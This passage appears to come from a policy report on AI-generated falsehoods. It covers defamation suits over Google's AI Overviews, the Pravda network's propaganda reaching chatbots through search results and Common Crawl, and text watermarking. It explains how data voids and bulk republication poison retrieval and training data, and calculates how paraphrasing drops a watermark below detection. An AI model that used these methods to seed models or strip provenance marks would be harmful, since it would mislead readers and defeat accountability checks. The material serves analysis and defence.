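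Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) lists the overview's sources: a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales, a customer review, an attorney general's announcement from April 2022, and a local news story about that announcement. The announcement named ten parties to a lawsuit over solar sales. Wolf River was not one of them, and according to the complaint, neither the announcement nor the local story mentioned the company at all. The complaint does not make that claim about the *Star Tribune* article, so the software may have taken the company's name from there and the lawsuit from the other two pages.

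Other searches produced different versions. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to people who had typed only the company's name. Hardly anyone searches for the same company twice in different words, so few readers would have noticed that the answers contradicted each other.

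Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost business. In March 2025, a customer who had read the claims cancelled a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive told the customer they were false. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, the case is considerably stronger than its predecessors because the company does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of economic loss.

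The only significant ruling so far concerns whether Google met the deadline for moving the case to federal court. Large companies often prefer federal court, partly because they fear that state courts favour local businesses. A defendant has thirty days to move a case after learning that more than $75,000 is at stake. On 14 March 2025, Wolf River served its complaint with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google waited until 9 June, 87 days later, and argued that it had learned the amount only from estimates it received that month, which ranged from $110 million to $210 million. Judge Jeffrey Bryan rejected this argument and returned the case to the Minnesota state court in January 2026.

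Wolf River will probably have to prove less than Walters did. Bernie Rhodes, a media lawyer, told The Daily Upside (2025) that an ordinary company, unlike a public figure, does not have to show intent. That is generally right, but Minnesota has an exception. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's supreme court required companies to prove actual malice against media defendants when the report concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. A lawsuit by the attorney general would surely qualify. To use the exception, Google would have to argue that it is a media company, which would be hard to reconcile with any later claim that its overviews contain only other people's information.

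Wolf River also claims presumed damages, which compensate for reputational harm without requiring detailed proof of it. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private claimant must prove actual malice to receive presumed damages if the subject is of public concern. Proving negligence would therefore allow Wolf River to recover losses from the cancelled contracts, but perhaps not presumed damages.

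### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity policies, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The parties settled within four months. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October. These included accusations of sexual assault and of shooting a man in the leg, and references to a criminal record and an ex-wife he never had. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate (Brittain, 2025).

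On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let Starbuck's defamation claim against Google proceed. Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the 22 statements at issue came after the errors made by Bard, Google's first chatbot, and that those errors matter because they help to show what Google knew. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) wrongly presents the ruling as one about Bard.

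Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He replied that they had reached his children, his colleagues, two strangers who asked him about them, and 2,843,917 other people, a figure he got from Google's own AI. Google objected that he was relying on the same software he accused of inventing crimes about him. Adams accepted the figure for the time being, because at this stage a Delaware claimant has to show only that a claim is possible. The figure was probably invented too, since a language model normally has no record of how many people have received a particular answer, but Google's logs should show the actual number.

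Adams did not decide the legal effect of Google's disclaimers because neither side had presented them in a form the court could rely on. She wanted to know how prominent they were, what they said and whether they appeared to people who searched for Starbuck. She also distinguished Walters's case, which ended only after evidence had shown what Riehl saw and thought. Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that a reader believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief, which helped defeat Walters's claim, would matter less there.

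The ruling shows more about how easy it is to begin such a case in Delaware than about how it will end. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), discuss the state's unusually permissive rules on what a complaint must contain. Adams noted that Google had assumed, for purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, and she took no position on whether Starbuck's claim would succeed.

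### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In the 1990s, while serving a prison sentence for drug dealing, he befriended a suspected serial killer to help the FBI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his claim that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as sentenced to life without parole, citing Wikipedia, and later as having murdered three women. According to Keene, the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. The software seems to have confused him with the man he befriended, who is serving a life sentence.

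Google argued that ordinary users would not take an overview as fact because of its disclaimers, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the claim to continue. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October with new examples. He says that on 15 June 2026 an overview again said he was serving a life sentence, in a North Carolina prison, and that in July and September others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The life sentence is a much stronger example than the other two. American law does not punish small inaccuracies in a statement that is true in substance, and Google can argue that "kingpin" exaggerates a real conviction.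 Keene responds that he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

The complaint asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and for what appears, despite odd punctuation, to be $250 million in another.

### Actual malice and repeated errors

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court defined actual malice as knowledge that a statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was. The term has little to do with spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court explained recklessness as publishing a statement despite serious doubts about whether it is true. Both definitions concern a person's state of mind at the time of publication, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

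No employee reads a sentence before an answer engine publishes it, so nobody at the company can have doubted it. Pages in the company's possession that contradict the sentence prove little. The newspaper in *Sullivan* had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement at issue, but the Supreme Court held that knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing it. A company that uses software instead of editors could therefore become almost immune to defamation suits by public figures.

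Starbuck and Keene both rely on their complaints to get around this. Starbuck wrote about Bard's errors on X in December 2023 and tagged Google's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams said this could amount to actual malice if the letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and those people could have stopped the claims but did nothing. She had not seen the letters and did not know whether they covered the same accusations.

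A complaint matters more in a case against an answer engine than in one against a newspaper. A newspaper has usually published an article by the time its subject objects, and a later refusal to retract is weak evidence of what the editors knew beforehand. An answer engine writes the text again for the next person who asks. Each new answer is arguably a new publication, and if the company already knows that the accusation is false, it can no longer argue that no one there knew.

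On that reasoning, the repeated false claim that Keene had a life sentence may be better evidence than anything Starbuck has. Keene complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025, and he says the company apologised privately for an unknown error. Somebody at Google therefore seems to have known that the claim was false more than a year before it reappeared. Google could still show that its engineers tried and failed to fix the problem, which might be careless but would not be reckless.

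A company could not safely refuse to read complaints, because in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. How much notice one complaint gives is a harder question. A letter about an invented rape accusation might not put Google on notice of an invented shooting, but after twenty invented crimes a jury may think the company should have stopped its software from answering questions about that person's criminal record.

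None of this helps if Section 230 applies. O'Kroley complained too, and Google was entitled to ignore him.

### The risk of fewer useful answers

The actual malice rule exists because the fear of lawsuits can silence true speech. Adams quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote that judges should dismiss weak defamation cases quickly to give reporters, bloggers and others "the breathing room they need to pursue the truth". Adams declined to make Delaware's rules stricter for that reason. But defending even a weak claim through the exchange of evidence is expensive, and a small AI company has less money for it than Google.

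OpenAI has already tried to avoid this risk by stopping ChatGPT from writing certain names. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue the company because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name or one of a handful of others. This protected Hood from false accusations, but people could no longer use ChatGPT to read about him or anyone else with the same name.

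A rule that made companies pay for every error would encourage many more such filters, but under the American standards a company is liable only if it was at least careless. Reasonable care would hardly require a company to stop discussing solar firms. The narrow check described in the previous section, which looks for the same accusation on a linked page, would have caught the error about Wolf River, which was not among the ten parties on the attorney general's list.

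True but poorly documented warnings may also be better protected in the United States than under the Munich judgment, because Section 230 may already cover a company whose software accurately reports what others have written.

Some disputes will never reach a judge who can clarify the law. In July 2023 Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine had merged information about him with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Microsoft persuaded the court to send the case to private arbitration, presumably because Battle had accepted its terms as a user. As of October 2025, Lambert had found no sign in the court's records that the arbitration had finished.

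### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the Section 230 question by amending the statute, and senators have proposed two quite different ways to do it. One was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in June 2023. It would have removed the immunity from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

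The Sunset Section 230 Act, which Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced in December 2025 with bipartisan support, would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. It will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The 2023 bill would have mattered most for the paraphrase in Lind's example, because courts seem likely to deny immunity for invented accusations anyway. Repealing Section 230 would also expose the search engine that copied the blogger's sentence word for word to liability. Courts would probably treat it as a distributor under the older common law, liable once it knew about the libel, and O'Kroley's complaint to Google would have helped show that Google knew.

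## The Pravda network: mass republication that reaches chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that translate and republish Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Its name means "truth" in Russian, and the network is not connected to the older site Pravda.ru. It has very few human readers and appears to serve a political purpose, unlike content farms, which make money from advertising. Its articles still turn up in chatbots' answers, though researchers disagree about how often and why.

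### Who runs the network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, studied the network in late 2023 and named it Portal Kombat. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites that produced no original content and republished other people's material in bulk. According to the report, the sites first covered local news from Russia and Ukraine, but after Russia's invasion in February 2022 they turned to the occupied territories and then to Western countries that supported Ukraine.

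VIGINUM attributed the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer who previously worked for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, counts more than 150 sites and more than eighty languages. In March 2026 the network's main sources were the Russian news outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and RT.

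For example, on 3 February 2026 the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, carried a short article claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had called the situation at the front catastrophic in a telephone call with the Belgian prime minister. Twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels repeated the story in languages including French, Romanian and Greek. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. Anyone who searched for it would have found a dozen apparently separate reports that all came from one page.

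The best-known estimate of the network's output comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. It sampled the sites and found an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.7 million a year. The group thought this was too low because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media, reports that DFRLab and the Finnish software company CheckFirst found more than 3.7 million items in total, which is compatible with the annual estimate only if most of the output is recent.

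### Whether the sites are meant for machines

The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that the network's site Pravda-en.com had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT.com. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) infers that the sites appear to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a tactic the group calls "LLM grooming".

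The inference that the network targets chatbots is plausible but unproven. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots are unlikely to have been its original audience. The operator may simply be paid to publish a lot. Translation software makes each extra article almost free, and a contractor can report the total to whoever funds the work.

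The evidence of intent is better for other Russian operators, though it does not show what TigerWeb intends. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." Bloomberg later obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, the agency planned imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. It built at least three of the imitation Wikipedias before a hosting company blocked them.

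### How an unread page reaches an answer

The quickest route into a chatbot's answers is live retrieval, the web search that a chatbot typically runs before it answers a question about a recent event. Even a page with few visitors can be retrieved if it is in the search index and its words match the question. VIGINUM found that the network uses search engine optimisation to rank higher. The company that runs the chatbot can remove known sites from the search results.

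Chatbots can also encounter the network's claims indirectly, by reading pages that cite it, such as Wikipedia articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts.

The slowest route is through training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. Part of the reason is that the network's main site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that lets a crawler collect them quickly. By contrast, pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, mostly reached the archive without their text because they load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's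 software does not run.

To find out whether a model had memorised propaganda, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word; Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The same test failed with Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test the Pravda articles because most of them are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

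DFRLab nevertheless considers it almost certain that the Pravda articles will skew future models. The failure with Reliable Russian News is a reason for doubt, since developers filter and deduplicate what they take from the archive. But the general worry has some support, as Waight, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Nature* that state-controlled media in training data influences how models write about politics. In a follow-up, newer models completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older models in the paper.

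### Tests of chatbots

In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues (2025) then ran their own test and published it in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review as *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Maristany de las Casas (2025) reported another test in *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

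Three more tests followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports its results. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, by the Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026), is the largest test.

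| Test | Questions and answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in three phrasings; 450 answers from ten chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim, including with only a warning to be careful | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts; 416 answers from four chatbots | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% |
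| Maristany de las Casas, published October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages; 300 answers from four chatbots | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18%, with only two links to the Pravda network |
| Demos, reported July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet; 3,000 answers from five models | Answers that supported or amplified the claims | About one in six |
| GDI, published October 2026 | Questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage; 128 answers from each of two models | Answers that repeated a contested or false claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
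| Greene and Shapiro, published December 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and news; nearly 90,000 answers from five models | Answers aligned with Kremlin narratives | Under 10% for propaganda questions, lower for ordinary ones |

NewsGuard asked about each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt that deliberately tried to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It did not publish separate rates for the three types of prompt, so readers cannot tell from its figure how often a neutral prompt led to a false answer.

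NewsGuard's audit is also weak evidence that the network caused the errors. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a falsehood, but only 56 of the 450 linked to the network's false stories, and chatbots sometimes included such links while correcting the claim. Some of the other answers may have drawn on the Russian outlets that the network copies. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but that number is an estimate of how many articles the network published, and the chatbots cited 92 of them.

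The low rate that Alyukov and colleagues found should also be interpreted with care. They put the same 13 prompts to each of four chatbots eight times, so the 416 answers cover few subjects. Overall, 34 answers (8%) linked to the network, all in response to ten narrowly worded prompts, and Copilot wrote almost all of them. Copilot linked to the network in perhaps 40% of its 80 answers to those prompts, while the other three chatbots hardly ever did. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the false claim, but about a third of the rest treated Pravda pages as one side in a set of "conflicting reports".

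Maristany de las Casas counted citations, which can be proper, as when a chatbot quotes Russia's foreign ministry on Russia's position. The results are more useful for showing the effect of wording. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT also cited an English RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani site outside the Pravda network.

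GDI's high figure combines answers of very different quality. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which had not happened, Mistral Large once answered "Yes, as of August 2026". Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repetition. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers to these questions. For Mistral, the shares were 48% and about 34%. Even the lower shares are high. Mistral also gave four different kinds of answer when GDI asked the Volnoye question eight times, so a user can learn little from a single try.

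Greene and Shapiro's test is the best guide to the overall risk because it covers thousands of questions, including ordinary ones about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. But an average over 6,000 questions can hide a few subjects on which the answers are usually bad. Tests that count only links may also miss some influence. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so GDI's staff had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

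### Data voids

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Some questions concern a data void, a subject on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. A chatbot that searches for "war in Ukraine" finds Reuters and the United Nations. If it searches for the capture of Volnoye, it finds TASS and sites that copy TASS, because other outlets did not report a capture that never happened. A newly invented story is in a data void until someone publishes a refutation.

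This explains why the figures can fall even if the software doesn't improve. NewsGuard's March test included the false claims that Zelenskyy had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, and that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump. By the time UTS (2025) published an informal retest that November, fact-checkers had written about both stories, and ChatGPT and Copilot called them false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's May audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting answers that avoided the question. The same count in March was 52%, although the questions may have changed.

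Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as a rival explanation to grooming. They argue that if the network had corrupted the chatbots, its links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only in answers to obscure ones. This is good evidence against widespread corruption of the models, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding of search results, because a propagandist would have most success where there is no competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates everything its sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and so does not seem to aim at voids. But a network that copies everything will fill voids without aiming at them whenever its sources cover subjects that others don't.

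The two findings are therefore compatible, as Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, also argues. A person who asks a chatbot how the war is going will probably never encounter the network's content. Someone who asks it to check a strange rumour from Telegram is much more likely to, and this person most needs a correct answer.

Publishers' attempts to protect their work may make the voids larger. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the leading newspapers in democratic countries usually charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media are free. A newspaper that has seen sites like BNN Breaking rewrite its stories has good reason to block crawlers, but doing so leaves chatbots with fewer reliable pages to read.

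### Why defamation and notice rules do little

Some of the network's stories do name a victim. One claimed that Zelenskyy had spent €14.2 million of Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler used to visit. He could sue, but the defendant is in Russian-controlled Crimea, where a Ukrainian or French judgment would be unenforceable.

Most of the stories defame nobody in particular. If a chatbot wrongly reports that a village has fallen, neither the villagers nor the Ukrainian army has a reputation that defamation law would protect. Public authorities often cannot sue either. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993), the House of Lords held that an English council could not bring a libel claim, because people must be free to criticise those who govern them. The misled reader has no claim, for the reasons given in the section on news organisations' names.

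Notices under the Digital Services Act work badly for a different reason, because a false statement about a war is usually not illegal in itself. Even if every article were illegal, reporting the roughly 10,000 that the network publishes each day would take about 170 hours at one minute per notice.

It would not help much either to make answer engines check that a linked page contains the same accusation, as suggested earlier for Google's AI Overviews, because the Pravda network supplies such a page, and usually several.

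### Sanctions and domain blocking

Sanctions avoid several of these problems because they need no victim, no plaintiff and no proof that a particular article is false. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) added Shevchenko to the EU's sanctions list on 15 July 2025 as the founder of the company that runs Portal Kombat. The EU listed TigerWeb at the same time, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* explains that a listing freezes the target's assets in the EU, bans EU citizens and companies from providing the target with money or other resources, and bars listed individuals from travelling to the EU.

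These measures hurt people with savings or business partners in the EU, but Shevchenko's entry mentions neither. The sites were still publishing in 2026. The sanctions also have gaps. Base's *Tigerweb*, a compilation of sanctions data, shows no match on the US Treasury's list as of June 2026, and DFRLab notes that Ukraine had sanctioned neither the company nor its founder.

The EU's broadcasting ban targets the original outlets. The EU's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies the ban by citing the outlets' part in Russia's invasion and their control by the Russian leadership. The ban covered 27 outlets as of August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026). EEAS reports that the Council extended it to mirror sites in 2026. Gript, an Irish news site, quotes a Commission press release that describes these as outlets "spreading the same content as listed propaganda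 media outlets". The Pravda sites appear to fit that description when they copy RT or RIA Novosti, but less well when they copy Telegram channels or TASS, which the EU had not sanctioned as of April 2026.

Internet providers enforce the ban by blocking domains. DFRLab found that several European providers blocked rt.com but that a mirror site RT had registered in March 2022 still worked throughout the EU. Providers also block too much. *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* (Van der Sar, December 2025) describes a list of more than 700 targets that the Dutch providers' trade association compiled from other countries' regulators, which included the Chinese social network Weibo and pirate television services.

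Better blocking by internet providers would still not keep banned sites out of chatbot answers, because a block only stops readers in Europe from opening the site themselves. The AI company's servers, which may be on another continent, fetch the page, and the reader sees only the finished answer. In October 2025 Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to clarify how sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) shows that the problem persisted eleven months later, when Reporters Without Borders raised it again.

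### Changes by AI companies and search engines

Some companies have clearly taken action. As of April 2026, DFRLab could not find RT's and Sputnik's websites through Google search in the EU, and in Greene and Shapiro's test Google's Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains. OpenAI told The Observer, which reported the Demos study, that it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns. Developers can also exclude sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a multilingual model's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Most companies do not publish which sites they exclude, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of filters from that of newly published fact-checks.

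NewsGuard doubts that exclusion lists can keep up, because the network keeps adding domains and its sources publish the same claims elsewhere. GDI's test supports the second objection. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove that exclusion makes no difference, but the results suggest that removing a source does not remove a claim when nothing on the web contradicts it.

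A rule about how chatbots word their answers may therefore help more than a longer list. If every page reporting the capture of a village relies on one government's statement, the answer could name that government and say that nobody else has confirmed the claim. Claude's answer about Volnoye did this, while one of Mistral's answers, from the same kind of search, began with "Yes".

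## Watermarks and content credentials: what survives republication

A reader who finds the same claim on twenty sites can't easily tell that they all copied one page, or that a language model wrote that page. A record of where content came from and how it changed, known as its provenance, would help. AI companies and camera makers now attach such records to billions of images, recordings and texts, but pipelines that rewrite text and re-upload files tend to destroy them.

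### Three ways to record origin

| | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The camera, editing program or AI tool that produces the file | The company that runs the model, at the moment of generation | The company that runs the model, in its own database |
| Who can read it | Anyone with software that supports the standard | For images, usually anyone who uses the company's checking tool; for text, mostly the company and those it admits | The company, and anyone who can make it open its records |
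| What a match shows | Who signed the record, and that nobody has changed the record since | That the company's model probably helped to produce the content | That the company's system produced this content or something very similar, and in a log, for which account |

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records content credentials. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began the work in 2021. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, a manifest, as a set of signed statements, cryptographically tied to a file, about its origin, its edits and any use of AI. A photograph's manifest might record which camera took it and that an editor later cropped it. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write one.

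A signature makes later changes to a record detectable, but it does not show that the record is true. A dishonest operator with a valid certificate could sign a false caption, and the signature would still pass the check. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the C2PA standard gives assurance that the signed information is accurate. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study, the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. Software that follows them can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. Other parts fall within an "exclusion range" that the check ignores. The study adds that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

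A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes slight changes to an image's pixels that people cannot see but Google's software can recognise. In audio, it embeds the signal in the waveform, and in video it marks the frames and the audio track separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that Google's checking tool can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of a clip's audio and none in its frames.

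Google has used its SynthID watermark since 2023. In May 2025, when it announced a checking portal in *SynthID Detector*, it claimed to have marked 10 billion items. A year later, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) put the figure at more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. People can now upload a file to Gemini, Google Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI made it (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*).

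OpenAI adopted SynthID watermarks for its images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both watermarks and metadata. Metadata can carry a detailed history but is lost when somebody takes a screenshot or converts a file, while a watermark carries much less information but is more likely to survive. A watermark can also hold a pointer to the lost credentials so that software can find them again. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, recommends this combination.

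Fingerprints and logs leave the file unchanged. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and stores so that it can later recognise a resized copy. A log records what each customer generated and when. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that such records would let a company identify a user after a complaint. They would also create a privacy problem, depend on the cooperation of companies in other countries, and fail when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

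### The arithmetic of a text watermark

Software can watermark an image by slightly adjusting some of its millions of pixels without anyone noticing. A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, and a short article may have only 200 of them.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that most later work uses as its reference. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word; the examples below treat them as words). Before each word, the software does the following:

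1. It feeds the previous word into a secret rule, which divides the whole vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part.
2. It raises the probability of every green word by a small amount.
3. It picks the next word from the adjusted probabilities.

When several words would fit, the watermark makes the model more likely to choose one from the "green" part of its vocabulary. When only one word fits, as when "Obama" follows "Barack", the small boost to green words changes nothing. A detector with the rule for selecting the green part can recompute it for each position in the finished text and count the green words, without needing the model.

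People who write without knowing the rule use green words at about the rate of chance. If γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, a text of T words should contain about γT of them. The detector measures how far the actual number, g, exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the amount by which the count normally varies. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has 100 green words on average, and the standard deviation is about 7.1. A marked text with 140 green words has z = 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which at this length means more than about 128 green words. In theory, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would be flagged.

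Suppose a rewriting site feeds the text to a second model that does not use the watermarking rule. A quarter of the words, 50, keep their marks, and 70% of these, or 35, are green. The other 150 are new and green only by chance, which adds 75. The total is 110, and z falls to about 1.4. About one in thirteen ordinary human texts would score as high, so a detector with a sensible threshold would not flag the text.

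| Text | Words (T) | Green words (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked article | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Marked article | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| The marked article after rewriting | 200 | 110 | 1.4 |
| A much longer rewritten article | 1,600 | 880 | 4.0 |
| Four-word alert, every word green | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the text's length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that length. At the same survival rate, a rewritten text would need to be about 1,600 words long for the detector to flag it. Content farm articles are often much shorter than that.

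Some of the most damaging machine-written statements are too short to carry a detectable watermark. The alert in the last row is as long as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", the false summary that Apple's software attributed to the BBC, and even a perfect watermark could not have identified that summary. The same applies to Google's four-word headlines in Discover and to a one-sentence accusation from an answer engine.

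Light editing damages a watermark far less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if somebody changed 200 words of a fully marked 1,000-word text in the most harmful way possible, the z-score would still be about 6.3. In their experiments, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, such as human writing the model had reproduced from memory. That is a weakness for news, which is full of names, figures and quotations that a model must not vary.

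The three-in-100,000 figure can also understate the risk of a false alarm. A phrase that happens to be green counts each time it recurs, so a repetitive human text can score too high unless the detector counts the phrase only once. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the z formula is an approximation, and false alarms are more common in practice than it predicts. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the risk also rises with the number of keys a detector tries. If every AI company had its own key and a newspaper checked each article against 50 of them, a three-in-100,000 rate per key would lead it to wrongly flag about one in 670 human texts.

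### The mark in Claude's text

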